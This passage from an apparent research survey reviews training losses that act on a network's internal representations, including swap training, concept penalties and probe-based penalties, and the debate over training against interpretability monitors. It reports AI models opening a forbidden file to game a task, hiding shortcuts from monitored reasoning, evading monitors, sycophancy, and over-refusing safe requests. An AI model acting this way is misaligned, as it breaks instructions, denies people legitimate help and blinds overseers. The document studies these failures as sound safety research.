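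Responsiveness is indirect evidence that the model uses its hidden thoughts, because it measures whether the answer follows the puzzle's rules, not whether it does so through those thoughts. The new loss acts directly on the thoughts, so the gain most likely comes from greater use of them. But its gradient also trains the layers that process the puzzle, and these could have improved the answer without greater use of the thoughts. Swapping thoughts between the original and edited puzzles in the supervised model would help separate the two explanations.

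This is still some of the best evidence that a decoding loss can make a model use the information it makes readable more, though it comes from a 124-million-parameter model on one task. The supervised model still failed to follow the edit in about 70% of the puzzles it had originally solved, so the loss did not make the steps fully faithful.

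## Losses that measure which concepts a network uses

Jin and colleagues rewarded hidden steps for being readable and hoped that the model would then use them. A loss can also target use directly, by penalising the network when a change to a hidden state has the wrong effect on the output. Espinosa Zarlenga's loss for concept bottlenecks does this by correcting every concept during training. Related losses don't need a concept layer.

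### Interchange intervention training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, start from a causal model, which here is a small program that solves the task through named intermediate variables. They assign each variable to a group of neurons and then use state swaps, normally a test, as a training step:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
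2. Run the program on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source.
3. Run the network on the base, but copy the neurons assigned to that variable from its run on the source.
4. Train the network to give the same output as the program.

Take a program that adds three numbers in two steps:

S = a + b

output = S + c

For the base (1, 2, 3) the output is 6, and for the source (4, 5, 6) S is 9. With S taken from the source, the program gives 9 + 3 = 12. A network that relies on the neurons assigned to S also gives 12 after the swap. A network that computes the sum elsewhere still gives 6, so its squared error is 36 even though all its ordinary answers are correct.

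The loss adds up these errors:

swap loss = sum over pairs of inputs of Loss(program's output after the swap, network's output after the swap)

The swap loss trains the weights that produce the copied state and, unlike a readout loss, also trains the later weights that have to use it. If the swap loss reaches zero, the network agrees with the program on every swap in the training data. Geiger and colleagues measure partial success by the share of swaps on which the two agree, called swap accuracy here.

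A network can do a task perfectly and still fail some swaps. Their smallest example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1:

h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2

h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2

The network answers "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1, which gives the correct answer for all four input pairs. The two hidden numbers are supposed to stand for the two inputs in each pair. But a swap that combines h1 from (1, 0) with h2 from (0, 1) gives 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers "false" where the program answers "true". The network agrees with the program on 26 of 32 swaps. After one training step on one of the failed swaps, it agrees on all 32.

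### What training on swaps achieved

In a larger experiment, an image classifier was given four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determined which of the others was the answer: 0 to 3 meant top right, 4 to 6 bottom left, and 7 to 9 bottom right. The test images had certain digits in positions where those digits never appeared during training. Geiger and colleagues assigned each digit's identity to one quarter of an early layer.

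Swap training was compared with two alternatives. The first was a probe loss, which trained linear classifiers to read the digits from the same neurons and passed the gradient back into the network. The second used extra training images, made by exchanging digits between existing ones.

| Training | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy, test images | Swap accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
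| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Probe loss | 99.6% | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Swaps | 99.6% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Swaps and probe loss | 99.6% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Extra images | 99.4% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps within the same position only | 99.4% | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The loss that made the digits readable did not improve performance on the test images by itself. Swap training did, but partly because it gave the network more varied examples. The successful version also copied states between positions, so the network learned from digits in places where it had never seen them. Swap training failed without these swaps between positions, and training on the extra images with no loss on the hidden states worked nearly as well.

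An experiment with BERT separates the two effects better. The task was to judge how two sentences are logically related, and the program had a variable for the relation between their verb phrases. BERT trained on extra data answered almost perfectly but had very low swap accuracy. With swap training, task and swap accuracy were both nearly 100% when Geiger and colleagues assigned the variable to layer 6 or later. The model could therefore do the task without the program's structure, and the swap loss made it adopt that structure.

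The method depends on choosing suitable neurons. In the digit network, assigning the variables to layers nearer the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to predict glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes, also warns that different assignments can give different results. Someone also has to write the program first, which is feasible for digit puzzles but not for most of what a language model does.

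### Penalising the parts left out

Swap training never touches neurons that have no variable assigned to them. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that those neurons can still affect the output. They give the example of a network with three nodes that should compute 3x + 2, with only one node assigned to the program's variable. The nodes could be

node 1 = 3x

node 2 = x + 2

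node 3 = −x

and the output their sum. Let x be 1 for the base and 4 for the source. The ordinary output is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Swapping node 1, the assigned node, gives 12 + 3 − 1 = 14, which is correct for x = 4. But swapping node 2 gives 3 + 6 − 1 = 8, although the program has no role for that node and the output should have stayed at 5. Nodes 2 and 3 normally cancel, so neither ordinary answers nor swaps of node 1 reveal them.

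Gupta and colleagues add a strictness loss for such nodes:

strictness loss = sum over pairs of inputs of Loss(correct answer for the base, network's output after swapping an unassigned part)

They used it to train 86 small transformers with known internal programs, so that researchers could check whether circuit-finding methods find the right circuits. In their main comparison of 16 tasks, swapping an unassigned part often changed the answers of transformers trained without the strictness loss, but had little effect on those trained with it.

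The loss still allows an unassigned part to make a constant contribution. Replacing such parts with their average values did no harm, but setting them to zero changed some outputs. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the circuits are not entirely the intended ones, although zeroing is also an unreliable test. Their models are tiny and each performs a single task, but for those tasks the combined losses come closer than a readout loss to what an overseer wants, because they reward the network for using the named variables and for not computing the answer elsewhere.

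### Can any network match any program?

With a finished network, researchers usually don't know which neurons hold a variable. They therefore learn a reversible map, φ, that translates the hidden state into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and translate the result back:

new h = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base) with some coordinates from φ(h_source))

The map is usually a rotation, which assumes that the network stores variables along straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any program for the same task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that every output is reachable from every layer, that the program's steps fit into the network in order, and that the network solves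 the task.

Because each input has its own hidden state, the map can act like a lookup table. It can compute what the program would answer after the swap, then translate back to a hidden state that makes the network give that answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

In practice, even a network that could not do the task could match the program. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The program had a variable for the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, Pythia models with random weights agreed with the program on 100% of the swaps, including on sentences not used to fit the map. Linear maps came close to 100% only in a fully trained model.

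This objection applies to maps fitted after training. Geiger and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues choose the neurons before training and then change the network, so a flexible map can't account for their results. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which describes a method for pruning networks, also avoids the problem by fixing the map in advance.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a more philosophical reply. Thomas Icard, who led the writing, also co-wrote the original work on swap training. The paper accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every program that some map can match to it, because a researcher can use the map to control the network. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the answer is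 the same for both pairs. If the child uses a general notion of sameness, the skill should carry over to pairs of arrows. A map tailored to shapes and faces is unlikely to predict correctly what the child will do with arrows.

Sutter and colleagues also note that their theorem doesn't guarantee maps that generalise. In their experiments, however, the maps for random models worked on new sentences of the same kind, so only testing on a different kind of input could show that they fail to generalise.

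Restricting φ to linear maps is not a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that combine two directions that are unconnected in the model. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is −3 for a masculine subject and 3 for a feminine one, and the second is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Only the second number affects the verb. "The man next to the counter" has the state (−3, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" has (3, −1). Replacing the first state's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the second state's component gives (0, 2). The second number is now positive, so the model continues with "are". The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender determined whether the verb is plural.

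This false success can occur without a normally inactive direction, unlike those described by Makelov and colleagues. The paper reports such cases in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A successful swap along a learned direction therefore needs further checks, such as whether the same method appears to find variables that the model doesn't need.

### Penalties on relying on a concept

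Developers often can't specify how a network should reach its answer but know one thing it should not depend on. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, turn rules about what a network should not do into losses in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They distinguish two kinds of rule. A rule about reliance concerns what a model bases its output on. For example, a model that screens job applications may register an applicant's gender but shouldn't let it affect the score. A rule about expression concerns what appears in the model's output or hidden states. For example, a chatbot has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, but it shouldn't write a harmful answer.

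Both kinds add a weighted penalty to the task loss. For reliance, the penalty is the average of ν², where ν measures how strongly an output score s depends on the concept. The concept has a direction v of length 1 in the hidden state h. Take the score s = 2·h1 + 3·h2, the direction v = (0, 1) and the state h = (1, 2). Three of the measures are:

| Measure | Definition of ν | Value in the example |
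|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of s along v | 3 |
| Gradient × input | Slope of s along v, times the component of h along v | 3 · 2 = 6 |
| Swap | Change in s when another example supplies the component along v | 3 · (−1) − 3 · 2 = −9, if the other example has h2 = −1 |

If the score gave h2 a weight of 0, all three would be 0. Like the strictness loss of Gupta and colleagues, the swap version penalizes any change in the output after a swap, but it applies to one named concept instead of everything outside a program.

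A layer can also lower the second measure by no longer storing the concept, which shrinks the component of h along v to 0. This still prevents later layers from using the concept, but a monitor can no longer read it from that layer.

### A vision result

Fel and colleagues tested these penalties on photographs of birds placed against new backgrounds. In all 2,066 training images, water birds were on water and land birds on land, so the model could classify every training image from the background alone. The researchers estimated the background direction by showing the model 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaging the difference between each bird's two hidden states. Each test bird also appeared on both backgrounds.

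With ordinary training, the image model DINOv2 had an accuracy of 51.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Adding the penalties at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. This is strong evidence about which concepts the network uses, because the test changes the background itself and keeps the bird the same. However, the method had help from the 64 pairs, which had no labels for the type of bird but included combinations of bird and background that were missing from the training images.

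When the image model was frozen, the choice of direction mattered more than the penalty. Accuracy in the worst group was about 90% using the average difference as the direction, and about 80% using the direction of a logistic probe trained on the same images. A direction that detects a concept well may work poorly for changing its effect, as Emneby and colleagues found with birth years.

### Penalties on expressing a concept

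When a model writes text, a probe can score each token for an unwanted concept. The expression penalty is the expected value of

sum over tokens t of γ^(t−1) · ρ(probe score at token t)

where ρ turns the score into a cost, and γ, which is at most 1, can give later tokens less weight. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task many times and learns from rewards, the program subtracts this cost from the reward.

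A loss can penalize a probe's score in two ways. If the loss treats the score as a fixed number, training only makes texts with high scores less likely. If the gradient passes through the score, training also changes the hidden states that the probe reads, even for the same text.

Fel and colleagues compared these options in a number game. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but the prompt gave only a range for the target. A file contained the exact target, but the instructions prohibited opening it. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With a penalty based on a probe or a similar direction, the model almost never opened the file and solved 96% to 98% of the games without it. Discarding the attempts in which it opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

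A model that succeeded without the file may not have solved the task as intended, because the target was always the lowest number in the range and the model could have learned that pattern instead. But its behaviour also carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, which were not part of the training. The original model opened that file in 30% of puzzles, the model with ordinary training in 99%, and the penalised models in at most 0.4%. The penalised models solved 48% to 71% of the puzzles without the file, compared with 26% for the original model.

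A reliance penalty also worked against sycophancy, meaning here a model's tendency to change its answer when a user objects. An earlier study had found that sycophancy rises when the language model OLMo 3 learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, although fewer than 1% of those answers look sycophantic. Fel and colleagues found that removing suspicious examples hardly helped. The gradient × input reliance penalty kept sycophancy near its level before this training and preserved almost all the benchmark gains. The swap version and another reliance penalty failed, so a penalty that works on vision models may not work on language models.

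### Whether the concepts stay readable

An overseer's ability to keep monitoring a concept after training has penalised it depends on how much of the monitor she is allowed to change. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels: reusing the original probe, refitting a linear probe, fitting a nonlinear one, reading another layer, and having a separate model judge the text. At the fifth level, the evidence comes from the text instead of the hidden states.

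The table compares the first two levels for the language models. The figures for the number game are accuracies, averaged over the two classes, and the others are AUCs. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

| Concept and training | Original probe before | Original probe after | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, reliance penalty | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.0 |
| Opening the file, no gradient through the score | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
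| Opening the file, gradient through the score | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, no gradient through the score | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | not given |
| Harmful answers, gradient through the score | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

Letting the gradient through clearly made the original probe less reliable, but a new linear probe could still detect the concept. The harmfulness figures come from single runs after 50 updates. In one run continued to 400 updates, the original probe's AUC fell to 0.30, so it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones, while refitted probes reached at least 0.83.

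Some of the bird experiments were exceptions. At the last layer, the penalties that gave the highest accuracy reduced the original direction's AUC to near chance. Even a refitted nonlinear probe failed to detect the background, so the layer had apparently stopped storing it. When the penalties acted on a middle layer, the original direction kept an AUC of at least 0.98, but worst-group accuracy was lower, at 85.9% to 93.8%.

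The probe tests for the number game and for harmful answers are also limited, because Fel and colleagues ran existing texts through the trained models, including the original model's attempts at the number game. The results show that a trained model still represents a forbidden action internally when it reads about one, but they give weaker evidence that a probe would catch the model planning such an action, which it now rarely does.

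A readable concept also doesn't ensure good behaviour. For harmful answers, the best reward came from a frozen copy of the original model and lowered the average harmfulness rating from about 0.70 to 0.01. But the selected models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, and with much longer training the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals.

### An earlier test on toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, also found that training with a probe need not ruin the probe. They gave toxic comments to Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, and collected five replies to each. A probe or a separate text classifier picked the least and most toxic replies, and the model learned to prefer the less toxic one. The probe only chose the examples, so no gradient passed through it.

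| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies | AUC of the training probes | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of the replies were toxic. Training with the classifier reduced toxicity slightly more, but it left toxicity the least readable from the hidden states, even though the classifier never had access to them. Probes may therefore fail after training even if they were kept out of it. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on preferences based on a probe favors keeping the features the probe reads.

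In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz did let the gradient through. They fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. Afterwards the original probes had an AUC between 0.942 and 0.958, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without the penalty. Retrained probes did about equally well with and without the penalty. This is much less damage than Fel and colleagues found, but the penalty may have been too weak to do more, since it also had little effect on the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 35% with the penalty and to 38% without it. They ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 35% and 38% is three replies.

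### The dispute over using interpretability in training

Many AI safety researchers think developers should keep interpretability tools out of training. The forum post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes two of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of unwanted thoughts favours better thoughts, but also unwanted thoughts that are harder to detect: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". He thinks developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need the tools that read its reasoning to detect misbehaviour.

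The argument resembles the reason for testing a probe on examples not used to fit it. Hidden states can serve as an independent check if developers train only on behaviour. But if they train on a probe's score, an improvement may reflect a change in the model's behaviour or only in the probe's reading. Wehner and Fritz cite several studies in which models learned to evade a monitor used in their training.

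A penalty can make a behaviour less visible without necessarily making it rarer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Written reasoning is different from a hidden state, but an overseer can use either to check what a model is doing.

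By contrast, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, another forum post, argues that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for what developers want, so experiments are needed to tell whether hidden states are a worse target than behaviour. It adds that some goals may be easier to specify in terms of a model's internals, such as getting a model to act for the right reasons and not only because it knows it is being watched.

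According to the post, a penalty also has a good chance of working when the network can do the task well without the unwanted concept. Training tends to find the easiest way to reach a low loss, so the penalty only has to make using the concept harder than using the alternative. Without a good alternative, training constantly works against the penalty. The bird classifier had one, since it could use the bird itself. The author is more worried about refitting a probe repeatedly during training, which probably makes the penalty more effective but pushes the model towards states that no probe can read. Fel and colleagues did refresh their direction regularly in the bird experiments.

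The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. A commenter on the post fears that companies will adopt any useful technique until someone shows that it damages monitoring. The author replies that such research is the way to find out whether a technique does so, and that interpretability has not yet been shown to work as a test of safety. Probes are also only one kind of tool, and others might still work if probes failed.

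The first post accepts the case against straightforward use in language models, but defends research on systems that store beliefs and desires separately, as its author thinks the brain does. For example, a person can feel distress from believing that a distant friend is suffering. The reward depends on the belief, but it mainly changes what the person wants and does not directly rewrite the belief. Training such a system would therefore put less pressure on a tool that read only the beliefs. Treating a probe's score as a fixed number gives a language model only some of this protection, because the same weights produce both its behaviour and the states the probe reads.

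The experiments of Fel and colleagues weaken the claim that training on hidden states quickly makes them unreadable, but an independent check is still needed. Refitting a probe requires labelled examples, which were available for opening a forbidden file and for harmful answers. Nobody has such examples for kinds of misbehaviour that developers have not thought of. Fel and colleagues worked with models of up to 32 billion parameters and say it remains unknown whether their results will hold for the largest models and training runs.
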